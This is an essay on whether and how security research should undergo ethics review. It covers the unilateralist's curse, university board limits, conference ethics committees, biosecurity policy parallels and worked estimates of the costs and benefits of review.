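
Few people deny that some studies are risky, so the dispute is mostly about the next three claims. A consequentialist needs all three, but a deontologist may not need the claim that review prevents more harm than it causes. If patients have a right not to be put in danger without a good reason, it seems wrong for the only judge of that reason to be someone who benefits from the study. Researchers would then owe patients an impartial judge, even if that judge usually agreed with the researchers. But a committee can't protect patients' rights if it can't tell dangerous studies from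 safe ones, so deontologists also need some evidence that review works.

### Twenty groups with the same attack

Suppose 20 groups independently discover the same attack, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group considers the matter honestly and has a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that at least one group publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the others can't undo it.

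*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when any one of several people can do something that affects everybody. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

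In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each agent mistakes the action for a good one about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

The agents in this model care only about the common good, and their errors average out to zero. The curse is therefore a reason to worry about researchers who judge alone, but not evidence that they are biased. Self-interest is a separate problem that makes the curse worse, as the table shows for the 20 groups.

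| Who decides | Chance that at least one group publishes |
|---|---|
| Each group alone | 64% |
| Each group alone, with a wish to publish that doubles its chance of error to 10% | 88% |
| Each group and its own reviewer, who also errs 5% of the time, but independently | 5% |
| Each group and its own reviewer, who repeats half of the group's errors | 40% |

A reviewer who thinks like the researchers helps much less. The 64% also depends on the groups making errors independently, but real groups read the same papers and share many assumptions. If all 20 groups always erred together, the chance of publication would be only 5%.

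Researchers could try to correct for the unilateralist's curse without a committee. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent ask what the action would be worth if everyone else able to do it had decided against it. In one version of their model, someone deciding alone should act if they estimate the action's value at anything above zero, but one of four agents should act only if their estimate is above 1. A forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, likewise argues that the curse doesn't afflict every agent. This correction is right in principle, but a team has to guess how many others have found the same attack, and a team that wants to publish has a motive to guess low.

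The groups could also compare their reasoning or hold a vote, but a group that asks 19 others whether to publish an attack has to tell them about it. If the group instead gets a second opinion from a committee that has promised secrecy, far fewer people learn about the attack. This is probably the best practical argument for having a committee.

### When one refusal is enough

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something good. If researchers at five universities plan a useful joint study, and each university's board has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing it, the chance that at least one refuses is 23%. A system with many vetoes can therefore be as bad as a system with none, so joint studies need one board whose decision the others accept.

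Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history may not support their advice to conform. People now admire many acts that most contemporaries would have opposed, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, emphasises this concession. A similar example in computer security is the full disclosure movement, which published flaws in products against their makers' wishes and taught the makers to treat researchers better. A committee run by the makers would have stopped it. But successes like these may be easier to remember than failures, and they are mainly a reason to keep the makers from controlling the committee.

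Society also has ways of catching individual mistakes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, imagines a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on for further development, because later stages exist to find such dangers. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Publishing an exploit is different from passing on the drug because attackers can use the exploit the same day, and no later stage will test whether it was safe to release.

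### What a university board may consider

The Common Rule defines human subjects as people whom researchers interact with to get data or whose identifiable private information they obtain. If the team that found the flaw in the clinics' appointment software opens one stranger's blood test, that patient is arguably a human subject, and the board may review the study. If the team uses only two accounts of its own and then publishes a script that lets amateurs download every patient's records, it has studied no patient, so the board has no authority even though publishing the script is more dangerous.

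Even when a board reviews a security study for some other reason, such as its interviews with clinic staff, it isn't supposed to weigh misuse of the results. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among a study's risks. This limit is sensible for social science, because a board shouldn't block a study of unemployment benefits for fear of what politicians will do with it, but in security research it excludes much of what makes a study dangerous.

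Some of the gap comes from how boards interpret the definition of human-subjects research. The boards that decided the Linux patches and Encore fell outside it could have decided otherwise, at least about the Linux maintainers. But no interpretation would cover the victims of a published exploit. Many countries also have no such boards, and USENIX warned its 2025 authors that boards are not expected to understand security research well.

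It would be simpler to review the risk to outsiders separately than to widen the definition of a human subject to include anyone a study might harm. If lawmakers widened it, the rules on consent would apply to the owner of every device in a scan, and boards would have to grant thousands of waivers.

### Who reviews, when, and with what power

Designs for such a review differ mainly in whether it comes early enough to change the study and in what happens if the researchers ignore it.

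| Design | Who reviews | When | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| University board (IRB) | A university committee | Before the study | Can refuse approval, but only for human-subjects research |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | A panel of professors from several fields | Before the grant is paid | Can hold up the money |
| European Union grants under Horizon 2020 | The applicants, then independent experts | Before the grant is paid | Part of the funding process |
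| US policy on dangerous biology (2024) | The scientist, the university, then the funder | From the proposal onwards | Can withhold or end funding |
| Self-assessment questions | The researchers | At any stage | None, unless a board adopts the questions |
| Pre-registration | Whoever reads the registered plan | Before the study | None, unless a conference requires it |
| Conference committee | Members of the programme committee | After the study | Can recommend rejection |

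Stanford's review covers risks to society, which the Common Rule leaves out. *Ten simple rules for building and maintaining a responsible data science workflow* describes a pilot in which applicants to one of the university's grant programmes had to consider these risks as well as those to human subjects, and revised their plans in response to feedback. In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported on the pilot's first year. All the researchers they surveyed were willing to use the review again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The researchers were also reporting their own impressions, and may have answered favourably because the panel controls their next grant.

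The European Union's version handles many more proposals by sorting them first. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, and two or more outside experts then screened the proposals that needed it. Only serious or complex cases went on to a full assessment. In one of the two programmes described, the funder's own staff checked proposals that raised no obvious issue, so they could catch problems an applicant had overlooked.

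Security researchers have proposed their own designs, which Hantke and colleagues summarise in their 2026 study of conference ethics. Reidsma and colleagues (2023) wrote questions about vulnerability disclosure that researchers can answer themselves and that boards could adopt. Good questions would help a student who has never reported a flaw, but they wouldn't stop a team from believing its own convenient answers. Dirksen and colleagues (2024) propose *federated* review boards to examine studies at an early stage. If institutions pooled their reviewers this way, a small university could have a scanning study checked by someone who has run one.

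Other researchers have suggested *pre-registration*, in which a team records its plan before starting, as medical researchers do. The conference reviewers in scenarios E4 to E6 needed such a record, because the submissions looked alike and the verdict depended on what each team had expected. But attackers could learn where to look from a public plan to search for flaws in a particular pacemaker, so the registry would have to stay sealed until publication.

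### How biologists review dangerous work

The United States began reviewing dual-use biology before anyone proposed similar review for security research. A 2024 federal policy covered two categories of experiment: work on listed pathogens and toxins that could produce certain dangerous results, such as making a disease resist treatment, and work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Scientists first had to check whether a proposal fell into either category. A university committee then confirmed the classification and helped write a plan to reduce the risk, and the funding agency had to approve. Proposals in the pandemic category also went through department-level review.

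The policy took effect in May 2025. That same week, an executive order required officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, with more independent oversight and stricter enforcement. The order suspended funding for the most dangerous work in the meantime and allowed the government to bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years. It also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the 2024 policy mostly didn't cover.

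Biologists can decide quickly whether most projects need review, because the policy names the organisms and the results to worry about. Security has no such list, and a list of dangerous products would be out of date within weeks. A list of circumstances might work better. Review could be compulsory if a team wants to do any of these:

- Run an experiment that could crash or alter computers whose owners haven't agreed.
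- Deceive people who haven't volunteered.
- Release a working exploit for a flaw that most users can't yet repair.

These conditions would exempt most papers but require review of the pump-crashing scan, the Linux patches and the clinic script. They would miss some dangerous insights, such as a mathematical weakness that an intelligence service could develop further. Any short list would miss some cases, but reviewing all research would also have major drawbacks.

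### How conferences began to review ethics

For most security papers, a conference provides the only outside check on ethics. Hantke and colleagues trace how the four leading conferences took on this role. In the 2000s, programme committees could meet in one room and discuss every submission, and reviewers raised ethical worries informally. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, in a single sentence. The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) followed in 2015, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) did so for 2017.

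Submissions have more than doubled since 2020, so a full committee can no longer discuss each one. In 2022 IEEE and USENIX set up research ethics committees, and some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed linked this to the outcry over the Linux patches. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two members of the ethics committee examine it, question the authors and make a recommendation to the programme chairs, who decide.

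USENIX went furthest, making a discussion of ethics compulsory for 2025 and allowing an extra page for this and a statement on open science. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the ethics section was missing. That figure probably counts only papers that the chairs turned away for breaking the rules, since leading conferences reject most submissions anyway. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the chairs' figures, which show that 350 of 2,385 submissions broke the submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. The drop suggests that authors learned to include the section, but it is little evidence that they thought harder about their studies. Nor does a missing section mean that a study was unethical.

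For 2026, USENIX asked authors for an appendix with a stakeholder analysis or another approach that they justified. The chairs could reject a paper without review even for misnaming the appendix. One useful rule required authors who had not told the maker about a flaw before submitting to give a convincing ethical argument for the delay. That rule would have helped the reviewer in scenario C, who had to choose between breaking a promise and leaving millions of users exposed.

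For 2027, USENIX made the appendix voluntary, though it still strongly encourages authors to write one. The chairs say they expect established kinds of research to need only limited ethical analysis, and want to save the effort for studies with new or substantial risks. The other conferences have never asked for as much as USENIX did in 2026.

| Conference | What authors write | Who examines a flagged paper |
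|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | An appendix if they wish; reviewers may ask for more | An ethics committee, as of early 2026 |
| IEEE 2027 | A compulsory entry on the submission form, which may be "None" | An ethics committee, which may suggest rejection |
| ACM CCS 2026 | A section outside the page limit, following the USENIX policy for 2026 | The chairs of each subject area |
| NDSS | Whatever the year's call asks for; the 2025 call cites the Menlo Report | An ethics committee |

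The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy encourages authors who write "None" to explain how they reached that conclusion. This is a good compromise, because a cryptographer can explain it in two sentences, while a researcher who scans networks carelessly has to either think about the ethics or write something false. ACM CCS tells authors that a university board's approval is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient".

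The 2027 USENIX rules still require an appendix on open science, in which authors must explain why they are withholding any code. Oddly, a team doing dual-use work must therefore justify keeping an exploit private, which is the more cautious choice, but doesn't have to justify releasing it, though reviewers may still object to the release.

A more basic weakness is that a conference reviews a study only after it has been done, so review cannot prevent a scan from crashing systems. The conference may not even control publication, since both USENIX and IEEE let authors post their papers online during review. Rejection can still deter later teams, but only if they expect someone to notice the ethical problem.

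### What 20 researchers think of the rules

Hantke and colleagues coded 99 calls for papers from 1998 to 2025, along with 37 review forms, and interviewed 20 researchers for 42 to 110 minutes each. Ten were senior, most of whom had chaired a conference or an ethics committee. The other ten were junior, mostly doctoral students.

The interviewees named four kinds of goal for the rules: protecting the outside world, shaping the research community, guiding individual researchers, and protecting the field's reputation. Two of them, who had spoken only about avoiding harm and legal trouble, thought the rules had already achieved enough. The other 18 also wanted researchers to become more aware of ethics. This difference explains some of the quarrel over compulsory sections. Making a theorist write a page about a harmless proof is a waste if the goal is to stop harmful studies, but not if the goal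 is to teach the habit of thinking about ethics, because theorists need the practice too.

More than half of the interviewees said ethics sections helped them reflect. But one chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the compulsory section, mainly because papers had been rejected over formalities. Two junior researchers said they copied wording from other papers or had a language model write the section.

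The interviewees also rated some proposals from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Proposal | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Teaching material for each research method | 4.60 |
| Outside ethics experts on the committees | 4.60 |
| Mentors for new committee members | 4.25 |
| Ethics training for reviewers | 4.10 |
| One ethics committee for all four conferences | 4.00 |
| A written summary of the ethics discussion of each paper | 3.90 |
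| A badge for exemplary ethics sections | 2.45 |

These ratings probably exaggerate the support, because the interviewers told people to ignore whether a proposal was feasible. Researchers who agree to talk about ethics for an hour also tend to care about it, and 20 people can't represent the whole field. Hantke and colleagues acknowledge both points. The lead author did the interviews without the head of the project, which should have made it easier for people to complain. The paper recommends an ethics section in every paper, with exemptions for authors who can answer four short questions about stakeholders, impacts, precautions and the decision to proceed. Co-author Ben Stock was a programme co-chair of USENIX Security 2026, which required such sections, so the recommendation isn't entirely disinterested.

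The best evidence for keeping some compulsory question came from an interviewee who said that the papers with the most ethical problems are those whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". These authors wouldn't think to write an ethics appendix if it were voluntary.

### Delay

Critics object that review slows down research that protects people. In the disclosure model from the previous section, suppose a committee takes two months to decide whether a team may tell a maker about a flaw. If attackers have a 1% chance of finding the flaw each month, the delay raises the expected harm before the patch from 6 units to 15. If they have a 50% chance, the harm rises from about 212 units to 403. So a private warning to the maker should never wait for a committee. The committee can review the *publication* while the maker writes the patch, which often causes no delay.

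Reviewing experiments in advance takes time, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how many harmless studies must go through it. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 studies a year, of which 20 would each do 500 units of harm. Full review stops half of the harmful studies it examines, but it also wrongly stops 1% of the good ones, which are worth 200 units each. The delay is a loss of 3 units per study. A checklist involves a loss of only 0.1 units per study and sends 100 studies to full review, including 16 of the 20 harmful ones.

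| | Full review of all 1,000 | Checklist, then full review of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful studies stopped | 10 | 8 |
| Harm prevented | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost of delay and paperwork | 3,000 | 400 |
| Value of good studies wrongly stopped | 1,960 | 168 |
| Net benefit | 40 | 3,432 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why reviewing every study could be nearly useless even if the reviewers were fairly good. The checklist does better, although it misses four of the 20 harmful studies. If careless authors filled it in so badly that it caught only four, its net benefit would fall to about 408 units, which is still more than that of full review.

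### Lack of expertise

University boards often don't understand what a scan can do to an old insulin pump. Conference committees understand this, but they may know little about ethics. Only 7 of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed had any training in it, including only half of the senior ones. Critics can fairly ask why a committee's judgment should replace the team's, since the team at least knows its own study.

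A committee can be useful without having better judgement than the team. In the example of the 20 groups, a reviewer who made as many mistakes as the researchers still cut the chance of a harmful publication from 64% to 5%, provided the mistakes were different. This supports having mixed committees. Two interviewees said that USENIX had brought philosophers into its ethics committee in 2025 and paired each with a technical member, and that this worked well. Philosophers won't know about insulin pumps either, so for some studies the most useful reviewer would be a hospital technician.

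### Box-ticking

People who must fill in a form often learn only what to write in it. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) says that advance review has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* adds that the forms go out of date as methods change. One senior interviewee compared strict ethics rules with strict password rules, which led people to reuse weak passwords.

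The worry is serious because a form that changes nothing still takes time. If each of the 2,385 papers submitted to USENIX in 2025 had needed three hours of work on ethics, that would have added up to 7,155 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Four short questions that took 15 minutes per paper would have taken about four months in total.

Questions that ask for facts are also harder to answer with borrowed phrases. A team can simply say yes to "Did you consider possible harms?", but "Which devices did you test your scanner on, and how many crashed?" requires specific facts, and somebody might discover a lie. Some researchers also respond to a rule with more than empty phrases. Davis and colleagues wrote their guide to stakeholders partly to improve their own research, and meant it for authors who had to meet the 2026 requirement.

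### Academic freedom

A review committee can stop research for bad reasons as well as good ones. It may dislike a topic, fear a lawsuit, or include someone whose employer makes the product being studied. Governments might use the committee to keep security flaws secret so their spies can exploit them. The damage could be hard to see, because researchers would learn not to propose certain studies.

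The objection that review threatens academic freedom applies much less to rules about methods than to rules about publication. Academic freedom doesn't entitle researchers to crash other people's computers, just as it doesn't entitle doctors to experiment on patients without consent. If a committee requires a team to test its scanner before using it, the team can still study the same question. Blocking a publication is closer to censorship and needs a much stronger reason. A reasonable rule would let a committee delay the release of a working exploit until users could protect themselves, but never suppress the finding that a product was unsafe. The committee should also give its reasons in writing and allow an appeal to people who don't work for the product's maker.

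Openness about past decisions would help too. One interviewee had seen a leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another conference accept it. Hantke and colleagues support publishing anonymised decisions so that authors can learn where the limits are. Some senior researchers were wary of written records, since a team may have knowingly broken a minor law. That concern justifies leaving out details, but reviewers should still publish their reasoning.

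Even a fair committee will sometimes stop a study that would have done good. A defender of review has to accept this loss, which the calculation above includes, and argue that review prevents greater harm. Researchers who think freedom of inquiry is a right, and not just a means to good results, will want the harm prevented to be much greater.

### Researchers outside any board

Universities and conferences have no power over most of the people who look for security flaws. In 2016 the security company MedSec found vulnerabilities in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took them to an investment firm, Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares and then announced the vulnerabilities. No ethics board had to approve this. Spy agencies, criminals and hobbyists don't need approval either, so critics say that review restricts the most careful researchers while the others carry on.

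Review can help even when it doesn't cover every group. Suppose 20 groups have the same attack, and 15 of them have an independent reviewer. The chance that at least one group publishes is then about 25%, compared with 64% if none of them has a reviewer. But if 200 groups outside any board had the attack, publication would be practically certain whatever the universities did. Review of publication is therefore most useful for attacks that few people could discover, and of little use for those that an amateur can find with a free tool.

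This objection doesn't apply to harm from the method. If a university team decides against a reckless scan, it crashes no pumps, whatever a company does the following week. The owner of a pump that keeps working has benefited even if someone else's pump stops.

Funders and customers can also extend review beyond universities. A government can attach conditions to its contracts, and a company that pays for reports of security flaws can refuse to pay people who copied its customers' data. Neither measure would have stopped MedSec, whose profit came from the stock market, and the law is better suited than a review committee to dealing with conduct like that.

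### Does review prevent harm?

Most of the evidence is indirect. The survey at Stanford suggests that early review can change a study's design. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed some researchers who had abandoned studies on ethical grounds, though not necessarily because of a board. One senior researcher told Hantke and colleagues that people could no longer do some of the questionable studies of 15 years ago. Hantke and colleagues also found words about ethics in 22.3% of papers at the four conferences in 2024, and in almost none in the late 2000s. None of these findings measures harm, and researchers may write more about ethics because their field's rules require it or because more of them now study people.

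Review has also failed. Boards looked at the Linux patches and Encore and decided there was nothing for them to review, and a leading conference then accepted the paper about the patches. But we can't judge from these cases how often review works, because they are famous for the failure, and a scan that a committee made safer doesn't make the news.

The claim that review would prevent more harm than it causes is plausible but unproven. It is most plausible for brief, early review of experiments that affect strangers' computers, because a simple laboratory test can prevent serious harm and the delay is short. It is least plausible for a rule that every paper include an ethics essay.

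Conferences could improve the evidence with little extra work. One interviewee suggested that ethics committees check a random sample of the papers that no reviewer had flagged. Suppose a committee checks 100 of 2,000 such papers. If it finds three with serious problems, reviewers have probably missed about 60 in total. If it finds none, the conference can be 95% confident that reviewers missed fewer than about 60, and can worry less about authors who skip the appendix.

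Dawson and colleagues want boards to examine studies after they end as well as before they begin. A security committee could contact each team a year after publication and ask how many devices had crashed, how many owners had complained, and whether anyone had used the exploit. It could then compare the answers with the team's predictions and its own fears. Teams may be reluctant to report damage they caused, so the committee should also ask the operators whose networks were scanned.
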